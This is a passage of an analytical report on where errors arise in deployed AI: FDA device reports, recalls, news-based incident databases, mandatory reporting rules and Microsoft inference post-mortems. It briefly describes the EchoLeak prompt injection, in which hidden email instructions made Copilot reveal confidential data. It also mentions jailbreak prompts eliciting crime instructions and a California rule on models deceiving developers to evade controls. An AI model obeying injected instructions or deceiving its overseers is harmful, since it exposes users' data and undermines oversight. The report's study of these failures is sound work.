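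Two researchers classified each report independently and then agreed on a decision, consulting a third when they were unsure. They first decided whether the problem was mainly technical (a "device problem") or human (a "use problem"). They then gave each event a single cause, either the root cause named in the report or the most significant factor that led to it. Their existing scheme for faults in health software had no category for an algorithm that produces a wrong result from good data, so they added one.

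Of the 266 events, 248 (93 per cent) were classed as device problems and 18 (7 per cent) as use problems. Two thirds of the events were hazards, such as inaccurate measurements that could have led to a wrong diagnosis. Another 43 (16 per cent) involved harm, and 11 were near misses in which a user noticed the problem in time, for instance to stop an overdose of insulin or radiation.

The table gives the causes. Its last column was recalculated for this report from the researchers' published counts, leaving out the 203 events in which the device captured no data.

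| Cause | Events | Share of all 266 | Share of the other 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device captured no data | 203 | 76% | – |
| Device captured faulty data | 15 | 6% | 24% |
| User made an error in settings, calibration or positioning | 11 | 4% | 17% |
| Algorithm error | 25 | 9% | 40% |
| Other software fault inside the device | 3 | 1% | 5% |
| Fault in displaying the output | 1 | <1% | 2% |
| Use against the device's instructions or outside its purpose | 7 | 3% | 11% |
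| Missing from the published categories | 1 | <1% | 2% |

The published categories add up to 265, one short of the total. The missing event must be a device problem, because the researchers counted 248 of these but their categories contain only 247.

### What the 82 per cent consists of

The 82 per cent figure combines the first two rows, which total 218 events. One model of mammography (breast X-ray) machine accounted for 184 of the 266 events and most of those in which no data were captured. Typical faults in this group were a scanner arm or compression plate that moved without a command, parts that came loose, and electrical components that overheated or sparked. Other machines failed to switch on or stopped in the middle of a scan.

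Most of these faults would have happened in the same way if the machine had contained no trained model. They reflect the reliability of X-ray equipment, and a hospital choosing between two AI tools that read scans would learn little from them. They may still be worth counting, because a patient whose scan breaks off may need a second dose of X-rays. Laboratories similarly count a lost tube as a preanalytical error, although the analyser did not cause it. Although the 82 per cent figure fairly describes what goes wrong with machines that contain machine learning, it is a poor guide to where errors arise once an AI system is in use.

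The 63 remaining events are more useful for that question. Of these, 26 (41 per cent) arose at the input stage, from faulty data or users' errors in settings or positioning. Another 28 (44 per cent) were algorithm errors or other software faults inside the device, which all belong to the model stage if it includes the serving software. The seven wrong uses and the display fault make up 8 (13 per cent). A small majority of the events therefore still arose outside the model, but the model stage is the largest of the three, and its share is far above the laboratory's 13 to 15 per cent.

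These shares are rough because they are based on few events and few devices. An "algorithm error" may be outside the trained network. One device in the study estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. It uses a trained network only to trace the arteries and then calculates the flow with equations from physics, so a wrong result could come from either step.

### Harm from use problems

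Problems with use were rare but often harmful. Ten of the 18 (56 per cent) harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems (13 per cent). The risk of harm was 4.2 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 2.5 to 7). Similarly, the most frequent errors in the Utrecht laboratory data were the least likely to do severe harm.

In one case, a radiotherapy planner moved the target area by clicking on the wrong function while working from home during the COVID-19 pandemic, apparently on a laptop with a small screen. Colleagues reviewed and approved the plan without noticing the error, and the first treatment went to the wrong place. In another case, a user had changed an ultrasound machine's factory settings, and the scan did not show signs of a leaking heart valve. The patient's treatment was delayed and the patient died, although nobody could say how much the delay had contributed.

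The breast X-ray machine does not explain the contrast. It accounts for 26 of the 43 harmful events, but the published descriptions suggest that only one of those 26 was a use problem. If no other use problem involved this machine, leaving the machine out changes the two rates only slightly, to 53 and 12 per cent.

The reporting rules are a more serious difficulty. Harmless use errors seldom have to be reported, but many harmless malfunctions do, so the use problems in MAUDE are probably a selection of the worst ones. This would make use problems look rarer and more dangerous than they are, so the true ratio could be well below 4.2 and their true share well above 7 per cent.

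The 43 harmful events had very different outcomes. In 23 of them, the harm was extra exposure to X-rays, usually from a repeated scan. The harmful events also include the study's two deaths. One of these came from an anonymous report that insulin-dosing software had lowered patients' blood sugar too aggressively, which the manufacturer could not confirm.

### Heart attacks with a "normal" result

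Six of the seven wrong uses involved a heart monitor sold to consumers. It records a simple electrocardiogram, the electrical signal of the heartbeat, and software sorts the rhythm into normal or one of several abnormal types. Five people got the result "normal sinus rhythm" while they were having a heart attack. (The sixth report was a complaint from somebody who had bought the monitor and then found that it was unsuitable for people with pacemakers.)

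In normal sinus rhythm, each beat starts in the right part of the heart and the beats are regular. A heart attack happens when a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle, and the rhythm can stay normal during one. The monitor may therefore have given the correct result in all five cases. Its labelling stated that it could not detect heart attacks.

The users took the result to mean that their hearts were healthy. One had a complete blockage of a major artery, put off going to hospital, and later wrote that the device had "said nothing was wrong". Another checked the monitor and called an ambulance two minutes later despite the result. Of the five users, two did not delay seeking care, one did, and one may have. It is unclear from the last report whether the fifth did.

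All five results would probably count as correct if the model were tested against expert readings of the same recordings. The failure occurred when frightened users with no medical training relied on a statement about heart rhythm to decide whether to call an ambulance. The manufacturer attributed the events to use error, which is accurate in the sense that the users relied on the monitor for something it could not do. But a manufacturer can foresee that people with chest pain will use a heart monitor, and what they will want to know from it.

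Manufacturers gave the same explanation for other devices. One wrote that "the incident was a result of user error", and another that "the system and software functioned as designed". The Macquarie researchers thought these manufacturers were dismissing the device's contribution to the incidents. They found two exceptions, both from a maker of radiotherapy planning software, which said it would consider making the product easier to use.

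Manufacturers filed nine out of ten reports, and they have an interest in blaming the user. Because the coding relied partly on the cause given in each report, they had a good deal of influence over which events counted as use problems.

### Errors in the other direction

Some safety reports record human errors as device malfunctions. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on AI devices from the FDA's list. They found that many of the reports coded as algorithm malfunctions described errors by technicians or analysts.

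In January 2019, a patient received a negative result from HeartFlow, a product that calculates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan. The patient later had serious chest pain, and doctors discovered that the result had been wrong. The company investigated and found that one of its analysts had made a mistake and that the software had worked properly. The Macquarie researchers classed a wrong negative result from the same type of product as an algorithm error, but without an investigation, a reader of a report can't tell an algorithm error from an analyst's mistake.

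Babic and colleagues found that many of the 231 malfunction reports for a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor attributed the problem to the user. In one, the user had been measuring with expired test strips. The only two reports coded as deaths were also about this monitor. In both, a relative had phoned the company to say the user had died, and neither report linked the death to the monitor.

The choice of devices affects the results as much as the coding does. Two products supplied 594 of the 943 reports (63 per cent): the DarioHealth glucose monitor, with 275, and a laboratory instrument that identifies bacteria, with 319. The Macquarie researchers, whose study is largely about a mammography machine, left out the blood glucose meters they came across because the approval documents gave no sign of machine learning.

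Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 per cent of the reports. If their table of products is correct, this claim is wrong, because the four largest product groups in the table make up only 82 per cent. A few products still dominate both data sets, so no percentage from either can be generalised to all AI devices.

The bacteria identifier also shows that a fault can be hard to assign to a stage. It compares a sample's chemical profile with a library of known profiles, and many of its misidentifications seem to have come from gaps in that library. These faults belong to the model stage if the library counts as part of the model, but to the input stage if it counts as reference material that the software looks up. Moving 300 reports from one stage to the other would reverse the conclusion of almost any tally based on this data set.

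### What the reports leave out

Many reports lack the details needed to judge what the AI contributed. In the sample that Babic and colleagues examined, every report lacked the location of the event, 32 per cent lacked the date and 30 per cent lacked the reporter's occupation. By their counts, 610 of the 943 reports (65 per cent) did not include whether the reporter was a health professional, although their text gives the figure as 73 per cent. All of these details were missing more often than in reports on medical devices generally. Manufacturers sometimes tried to find out more but failed, as when a user of the glucose monitor refused to help with troubleshooting.

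The standard problem codes do not make up for this. In the FDA's counts for all devices from June to October 2026, the most common code was for incorrect or imprecise results or readings, with 250,506 entries. That code describes a symptom that a dirty sensor, a poorly trained model or a wrong setting could each produce. Another 71,178 entries carried a code for events with no identified device or use problem.

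Information is also lost when manufacturers combine several events in one report. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study of these summary reports. The FDA said it had stopped accepting them in 2019 but continued to allow them through unpublished exemptions. In 38 per cent of the reports studied, the manufacturer chose "insufficient information" as the device problem. In 11 per cent, it wrongly described the report as covering a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events. The study covered all medical devices, so its figures may not hold for those that use AI.

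Some faults do not produce a reportable event. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that gives a patient an 80 per cent chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. This result alone does not show a malfunction, because the model predicted that one in five such patients would be healthy. If only 30 of 100 patients given the same 80 per cent chance have the disease, the model is clearly wrong, but somebody has to compare all 100 results to find out. A reporting system built around single events will miss such faults, including the poor accuracy of a widely used sepsis prediction model, which researchers discovered by checking its results across many patients.

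Stroke software is an example that suggests many failures go unreported. The Macquarie researchers' search included software that detects blocked arteries in the brain, but they found no reports about it, even though the FDA had warned hospitals that staff might not understand what it was for. Given the detection rates mentioned earlier, the software almost certainly missed some blockages, but a radiologist who finds one on the scan may see the miss as an ordinary limit of the tool and have no reason to report it.

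Problems in the use stage can go unreported in the same way. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage tool so unhelpful that doctors stop looking at it. Neither the doctors nor the manufacturer would file a report, because nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has been injured. A device with few reports can still pose a risk. A platform that sends patients' heart-rate alarms to staff had only two reports in the data set, and in both it had failed to deliver an emergency alert to the people who should have received it.

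Most AI devices have no adverse event reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found 489 reported events across 691 devices, all of them involving just 36 devices. The other 655 may be safe or little used, or their adverse events may have gone unreported. MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports, cannot show which, because it does not record how often a device is used. Trials do not fill the gap. Of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025, only three had been tested for their effect on outcomes such as death or readmission (Lunde, 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*).

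### Recalls

A recall can be better evidence about causes, because the manufacturer is expected to investigate what went wrong and the FDA can check its reasoning. Recalls include corrections as well as removals, so a manufacturer can carry one out by fixing its software. Four studies of AI device recalls differ on the most common problem.

*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues) counted the root causes in the FDA's recall records. Lin and colleagues sorted recalls by their stated reasons. A study led by Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, covered by MedTech Dive, grouped recalls by what the device had done wrong. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead examined the problems people had reported with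 recalled devices.

| Study | Devices | Recalls | Most common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | 162 recalls | Software design (42% of recalls) |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 113 recalls of 40 devices | Software issues (75% of recalls) |
| Dai's study, in MedTech Dive | 950 | 182 recalls of 60 devices | Diagnostic or measurement errors |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 recalled devices | Usage problems (reported for 12 of the 43) |

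The first three results are compatible, since badly designed software can produce a wrong measurement. The fourth seems to contradict them. Chen and colleagues found that use error caused only 2 of the 162 recalls they studied, about 1 per cent, whereas Ren and colleagues write that use-related deviations most often triggered recalls.

The data from Ren and colleagues do not support such a strong statement. They recorded whether each type of problem had ever appeared for a device in MAUDE or in the safety notices of 18 European countries, so a device with a recorded usage problem could have been recalled for a different reason. They estimated that devices with a recorded usage problem were recalled at 3.3 times the rate of devices without one, but the 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.97 to 10.7, so the data are also compatible with no difference. Usage problems were only slightly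 more common among recalled devices than other types of problem, with 12 devices compared with 11 for software and 10 for wrong output.

Recalls will always understate problems at the use stage, because a recall can correct a product but not how people use it. The 1 per cent in Chen and colleagues' data therefore does not measure how often users make mistakes. Use error was also a rare cause of recalls for other devices approved through the same route, accounting for only 273 of 43,100 (0.6 per cent).

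The FDA's root causes for recalls don't separate trained networks from the ordinary code around them, so a recall attributed to software could involve either. In addition, 37 of the 162 recalls were still under investigation. Lin and colleagues give a short example for each of their 40 recalled devices. One product could bring up another patient's scan during a comparison, similar to the retrieval fault in the invented head scan case. Others flipped images, lost data in transmission or started up too slowly. Only one example, "low sensitivity", plainly describes a detector that missed too many cases. These examples suggest that the software faults behind recalls are mostly in the surrounding code, but a single line per device is weak evidence.

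Hardware also accounts for many of the recalls. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers had recalled 12.1 per cent of the devices that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1 per cent of software-only devices. The combined devices made up 29 of the 43 recalled. As with the mammography machine, a large share of the failures counted under "AI devices" are failures in scanners and other machinery.

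### Attempts to get better reports

Sebin and Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, argue that device reports rarely separate the AI from the hardware, data transfer, workflow and users around it. They propose that each report should identify the software version, the state of the input, the output, what the user did with it, what happened next and, where possible, how many times the system was used. With these details, a researcher could assign most events to a stage without relying on the manufacturer's opinion. The software version matters because products change after approval. Sebin and Sebin cite a 2026 study in which 44.9 per cent of radiology AI devices had received software updates.

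In August 2026, ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors, giving hospitals in the United States another way to report them (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). In November, ECRI said it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals, and it was still looking for hospitals to take part (Health Data Management, 2026, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*). ECRI's head urged buyers to decide in advance how they would detect a failure and who could take a device offline.

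## Incident databases built from news reports

Public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on journalists rather than manufacturers, and they cover every kind of AI, not only medical devices. Hoffmann linked 89 of 200 randomly selected incidents from one of these databases to "AI failure", the most common of six mechanisms of harm. That category includes any error or malfunction of the system, even one caused by bad input, so the 89 incidents do not show how often the model itself was at fault. This broad definition explains most of the apparent contradiction with the device reports, in which algorithm errors accounted for only 9 per cent of events.

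### How the databases choose and code events

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls starting work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because companies had no shared record of failures and kept repeating the same mistakes. The database follows the example of aviation, where airlines and regulators learn from an archive of past accidents. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes "an alleged harm or near harm event" that involves AI. According to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*, experts disagree about what AI is, so the editors apply a set of rules that they keep extending.

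The editors group all reports of the same event into one incident. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The database has grown since, and its newest entry in September 2026 was number 1,697. One incident can include many separate harms. An entry about a biased algorithm, for example, may cover thousands of decisions.

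Many entries involve no fault in the AI. Of five recent incidents on the AI Incident Database's front page that September, two concerned police officers who had used a licence-plate reader to track women. A third concerned a man who had allegedly made sexual images of a former neighbour, and a fourth concerned a student who had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack. Only the fifth involved a wrong output, a false claim of drug use that an AI note-taker had added to a patient's medical record. One of the articles about the police officers dated from October 2022, so an incident can enter the database years after it happened.

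The OECD's monitor uses language models instead of editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models pick out the events that look like AI incidents or hazards, then classify each article separately. Each event takes the most common label among its articles, so an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a hazard. Another model then writes a summary and fills in details such as the country and type of harm. The OECD gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards a day, about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

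The monitor's speed is a disadvantage for studying causes, because it adds articles to an event for only four days. Later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so if an investigation finds the cause after six months, the original record will usually not include that finding.

The third project, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to classify events from the AI Incident Database rather than collecting its own. It has classified 1,600 of them, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. One of its categories is whether a human or an AI caused the harm, but this doesn't reliably separate faults outside the model from faults inside it. The AI Incident Database's definition of a human cause includes choosing poor training data, which is a fault in the model, and the AI category covers any decision or action by the system, whatever input it received.

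MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, while the share attributed to humans has risen. The capability share could fall without systems failing less often, because it also depends on how many other incidents are reported. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of reported incidents, and many of these are deliberate fakes. The total has also grown. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites counts from Stanford University's AI Index of 149 incidents in 2023 and 362 in 2025. If the share of capability failures had halved over those two years, their number would still have risen by about a fifth.

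Nobody knows how accurate the tracker's classifications are. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers independently classified 10 incidents. Their agreement on severity of harm was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Language models did about as well as the reviewers on most questions, but that is a low standard where the reviewers disagreed. The tracker's team plans a larger study.

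### Hoffmann's six mechanisms

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Hoffmann works, had annotated more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms of harm from these cases. The cases were not randomly selected, and the database had grown by more than half since 2023, so Hoffmann then tested the categories on a random sample of 200 incidents.

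| Mechanism | Source of the harm | One of Hoffmann's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer built the system to do harm | Apps that make sexual images of people without their consent |
| Misuse | A user turns a system to harmful ends against the developer's intentions | Forum users who cloned celebrities' voices to produce hateful recordings |
| Attack | Somebody interferes with the system or gets round its safeguards | Prompts that made ChatGPT give instructions for crimes |
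| AI failure | The system makes an error, malfunctions, gets worse over time or gives biased output | An algorithm that wrongly cut disabled people's hours of home care |
| Failure of human oversight | People fail to notice or correct what the system does | Drivers who stop watching the road in a partly automated car |
| Integration harm | A working system has bad side effects where it is used | Starbucks scheduling software that gave staff unpredictable hours |

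The last three mechanisms are unintentional and correspond loosely to the stages of use. An AI failure can start at the input stage or the model stage, while failed oversight occurs at the use stage. Integration harm often starts with the decision to use a tool in a particular place, as with the gunshot detector that Chicago's police adopted.

AI failure contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents, or 44.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 38 to 51). Another 48 involved either misuse or harm by design, but Hoffmann could not tell which, because outsiders rarely know which model someone used. Hoffmann writes that most incidents arose from unintentional mechanisms. If "most" means more than half of the 200, at least 12 incidents must have involved failed oversight or integration harm without any AI failure.

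These are shares of the database rather than of all harm from AI. Hoffmann does not report how closely a second coder agreed with the classifications, and the MIT pilot suggests that agreement on such questions can be poor.

### Why AI failure looks so common

The category of AI failures is broad enough to include at least four of the eleven faults in the invented head scan case: the blurred images that hid the bleed, the other patient's scan that led to a wrong score, the low score for a good image, and the server that ran out of memory. The renamed scan type that stopped the routing software from forwarding the images might count as a fifth. Of these, only the low score for a good image is a fault in the trained network.

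The closest match in the Macquarie study of MAUDE is therefore its category of "device problems", which made up 93 per cent of events, rather than its much smaller "algorithm error" category. Hoffmann's 44.5 per cent is low by comparison. The news database includes many fakes, frauds and other deliberate harms, which hardly ever appear in device reports. Leaving out the 48 incidents of misuse or harm by design raises the share with an AI failure to 59 per cent, if none of those 48 also involved an AI failure.

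Hoffmann's example of the home care algorithm illustrates the problem. Arkansas used it to calculate from a health questionnaire how many hours of care a disabled person should receive. It handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy wrongly, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19 per cent of the people in the programme. The system clearly failed, but a mistake in scoring a questionnaire need not involve a trained network. Despite continuing complaints, the state agency and the software's supplier did not find the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Their failure to follow up the complaints probably caused much of the harm.

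Hoffmann allowed an incident to have several mechanisms, so the category counts add up to more than 200, and human failures can also occur among the 44.5 per cent of incidents that had an AI failure. Hoffmann discusses partly automated cars under both kinds of failure. The software may miss an obstacle while the driver is looking away, and the US road safety agency found many crashes in which the car handed control back less than one second before impact. A driver cannot do much in that time, so the manufacturer was partly responsible for the failure of oversight too.

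Suppose that 100 crashes each involved both a software error and an inattentive driver. Under Hoffmann's method, all 100 would count as both AI failures and oversight failures. A coder who had to choose the earliest fault might attribute them all to the software, while one who looked for the last chance to prevent the crash might attribute them all to the driver. By contrast, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) assigned a single primary failure mode to each of 1,331 incidents involving children, as van Moll and colleagues did with laboratory errors.

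The purpose of a study also influences what its coders find. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 privacy and ethics incidents and attributed many of them to organisational causes. An organisation's decision to release a biased model could correctly be coded as an organisational cause in that study and as an AI failure in Hoffmann's.

### The English-test case

Hoffmann's main example of failed oversight concerns immigrants to the United Kingdom who had to take a test to prove that they spoke English. The test provider, ETS, used voice recognition software to catch people who had paid somebody else to sit the test. The software looked for the same voice on several candidates' recordings. If it flagged a test, two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared the result invalid.

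Over three years, the software flagged 97 per cent of the recordings. The reviewers declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and all the rest questionable. ETS passed the list of invalid tests to the government, which cancelled the candidates' visas and began deporting people.

A flag that appears on 97 per cent of recordings contains almost no information. If one candidate in five had cheated and the software flagged all of them, the probability that a flagged candidate had cheated would be 0.20 divided by 0.97, or 20.6 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for all candidates. Whatever the true rate of cheating, a flag could multiply the probability by at most 1.03. The reviewers therefore had to find nearly all the evidence themselves.

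Hoffmann thinks that automation bias and anchoring probably influenced the reviewers. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Anchoring is the tendency to start from a suggested answer and adjust too little. Both are plausible, but Hoffmann acknowledges that it is unclear whether the reviewers were experts or had any training in comparing voices. People who could not tell the voices apart might have made the same decisions without any bias towards the machine.

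The harm could have been avoided at three points or more. Better software would have flagged fewer honest candidates, reviewers with a reliable way to compare voices could have cleared those who were flagged, and anyone who looked at the totals could have seen that something was wrong without listening to a recording. Hoffmann points out that this kind of bias is hard to detect in single decisions but shows up across a large set, and that apparently nobody checked. Somebody could also have asked how reliable the list was when the government decided to act on it.

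A coder could reasonably classify the case as an AI failure, a failure of oversight, or both. The harm required both the software's error and the reviewers' agreement. Requiring two people to confirm each result may even have made the list look more trustworthy to officials than the software's output alone.

### What the older taxonomy records

The AI Incident Database also hosts a taxonomy of technical causes called Goals, Methods, and Failures. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), an annotator records the system's purpose, such as face recognition; the technology it used, such as a transformer (the type of network behind most language models); and the technical fault that caused the failure. The annotator marks each label as "known" or "potential", which is useful because a news article often supports only a guess.

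The causes listed in the database can still be too general to help anybody fix the problem. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities. The database lists the cause as "distributional bias", meaning that the data gave a skewed picture of the world. This would be a fault in the model, but the label doesn't show how the fault arose. The chatbot might have learned the remarks from its training text, or the people who rated its answers might have had poor instructions.

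They also cite two accidents involving the same type of self-driving vehicle. Unexpected braking triggered one, and a misidentified stop sign triggered the other. A taxonomy without enough context could assign both accidents the same type of harm and the same technical cause, although engineers would need to fix different things.

The taxonomy's cause field is designed for technical failures, so it has no natural place for human errors, such as a radiologist overlooking a message or a reviewer agreeing too readily. Counting its entries would make AI incidents look almost entirely technical. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of the hosted taxonomies to the whole database, so even technical causes are recorded for only some of the incidents. They also warn that categories based on technology become outdated quickly. For example, a list drawn up before transformers existed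 would now put most incidents under "other".

### What journalists leave out

Hoffmann expects press coverage to favour dramatic events and topics people are already arguing about. This probably makes misuse look more common than it is and integration harm less common. A fake video of a politician is a more obvious story than a scheduling tool that slightly worsens thousands of people's working weeks. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* found that coverage of some types of incident grew, coverage of others came and went, and coverage of others shrank relative to the rest. A change in a database's percentages can therefore reflect a change in news coverage rather than in the incidents themselves.

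Press selection also affects where failures seem to occur. A user can take a screenshot of a chatbot's wrong answer. When nobody reads a correct warning, there is no such evidence to share, and only the hospital or company involved may know about it. News databases therefore probably undercount failures at the use stage, except when a court case or inquiry brings them to light, as with the wrongful arrests that followed facial recognition errors.

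Articles also often omit basic technical details. Daniel Atherton, who has written entries for the AI Incident Database, told TIME that reports of a scam on Facebook or Instagram implicate Meta, which owns both, but usually leave out which tools the scammers used. If the tool isn't named, nobody can find out whether its developer had safeguards or whether they failed.

Researchers who use the databases can lose further detail. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) combined 9,705 entries from three collections and represented each with one media article. This was reasonable for classifying how organisations respond to incidents, but it would be a poor basis for finding causes, because the first article about an event usually appears before anybody has investigated.

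Some harms don't occur as a single event that the news could report. Sidhu and colleagues mention harms that look insignificant one at a time but become severe when added together. Hoffmann gives the example of Amazon's search engine. No single search result would have made the news, but an audit that ran many searches found that the engine was ranking products with vaccine misinformation above those with accurate information.

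### What a report would have to contain

To find out whether a model was at fault, an investigator needs the input it received. The fault is in the model if it gives the same wrong answer to a corrected version of that input, and in the input if the answer becomes right. Ezell and colleagues say that reconstructing an AI agent's failure requires complete logs of inputs and outputs, the exact version of the model, its settings, and the state of any tools it used. They also want logs from each surrounding component, so that an investigator can see whether a filter or connecting code changed something on the way.

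News articles contain almost none of this. Even a well-documented security flaw can remain unexplained, as with EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information shows that the filters around the model did not stop the instructions, but not whether the model mistook them for the user's request or recognised them as suspicious and obeyed anyway. Those two faults might need different repairs, and Ezell and colleagues argue that only the logs and the model's written reasoning could help distinguish them.

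The table applies the same approach to the English tests and extends it to the people who used the output.

| Stage | Record | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The original recordings and the names attached to them | Whether noise or mixed-up files caused false matches |
| Model | The software's version, settings and score for each recording | Whether it also found false matches in clean, correctly labelled recordings |
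| Use: interpretation | What each reviewer heard, and whether they knew the software's result first | Whether they judged the voices independently |
| Use: handoff | The list that ETS sent to the government, with any warning about errors | Whether officials knew how unreliable it was |
| Use: follow-up | Running totals of flagged, confirmed and cleared tests | Whether managers could have noticed that nobody was being cleared |

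Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting form that covers part of this. It has fields for the model's version, how people were using the system, and the suspected causes, which can include data, the model, user behaviour and the organisation. Reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and can send a corrected report later. The form has no field for who saw an output, when, and what they did next, so failures at the use stage could still be hard to trace. Sebin and Sebin do propose that device reports include what the user did with the output.

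Records may also be missing by the time someone needs them. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, according to Ezell and colleagues, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some customers opt out of storage. A candidate who lost a visa a year after a test would be far too late to get records kept for only 30 days. Storing logs for longer is also risky, because they contain people's private conversations. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping them longer where serious harm is more likely, such as when an agent has access to somebody's bank account.

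### Mandatory reporting

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 gives companies two days to report disrupted infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents.

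Article 73 applies to "high-risk" AI, a legal category for uses such as medical devices and recruitment. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 reports are therefore unlikely to provide much evidence until those duties apply. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and the European Commission has published a separate form for those reports.

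Unlike the FDA's rules for manufacturers, the EU definition leaves out near misses and hazards. A European collection would therefore miss most hazards like those that make up most of the Macquarie study, and the chance to learn from them before someone is injured.

Researchers may also learn less about causes from the Commission's forms than they would like. Sidhu and colleagues report that a first report needs only short answers about what went wrong and the likely cause, and that the definite root cause follows in the final report. The questions about who was affected focus on users, but *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that most of the 499 incidents it analysed harmed people who had not interacted with the system. The candidates in the English-test case had never used the voice recognition software either.

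California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, goes further by requiring developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, even if no harm results. The law otherwise covers only extreme events, such as deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model.

Companies have better information than any of these databases, but McGregor thinks they have good reason not to share it. A frank account of how a product hurt someone could become evidence in a lawsuit. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar suits were pending. Many companies collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without calling anything a harm.

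McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, since they already have procedures for sharing information about software vulnerabilities and companies are less likely to resist. This may be the most realistic way to start, but a collection limited to security incidents would exclude the English-test case and the Arkansas algorithm, because neither involved an attack.

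## Fault records from companies that run AI services

Companies that run AI services keep records of many failures that never reach the press. In a Microsoft study of 156 serious incidents, engineers traced 94 to the program that runs the models and none to a flaw in a trained network. But they could hardly have found such a flaw, because all 156 incidents involved an error code, which a fluent wrong answer does not produce. Other company records do cover wrong answers, and some describe answers that got worse even though the trained network had not changed.

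### What a post-mortem records

A post-mortem is an account of a failure that engineers write after restoring the service. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) draws on Microsoft's post-mortems, server logs and incident database. It describes the post-mortems as covering the root cause, the fix and any follow-up work. With such records, an engineer can trace a failed request from where it arrived to the program that failed to answer it, whereas the customer sees only an error message.

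Most of these failures would be too minor to make the news. Automated monitors caught 115 of the 156 incidents (74 per cent) before any customer reported them. All but six were confined to one endpoint, the address through which customers reach a particular model. In 75 cases the engineers only monitored the problem, typically because it was clearing up by itself.

People outside these companies learn much less about faults than people inside them. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected services for programmers but no cause eight minutes after it appeared on the company's public status page. The title could fit a bad model update, a faulty server or a changed instruction. Detailed public post-mortems are unusual. Anthropic published one in September 2025, in which it said it doesn't typically share so much technical detail (quoted in Willison, 2025).

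### Serious incidents at Microsoft

Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, who work at Microsoft, studied a service that runs language, vision and speech models for customers. The service rates incidents from 0, the most critical, to 4. A rating of 2.5 means an incident was as serious as a 2 but was resolved during business hours. Their data include every incident from April to June 2025 rated 2 or 2.5, but none rated 0 or 1.

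| Category | Main faults | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Misconfigured deployment templates, faulty machines | 31 | 20% |
| Model configuration | Missing or wrong headers (81%), invalid outputs due to wrong settings (19%) | 25 | 16% |
| Inference engine | Timeouts (40%), exhausted resources (29%), crashes (12%) | 94 | 60% |
| Operations | Faults during rollouts, badly set alerts, uneven routing of requests | 6 | 4% |

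The inference engine is the program that loads a model's parameters and carries out each request. Headers are labels sent with a request to specify how the software should handle it.

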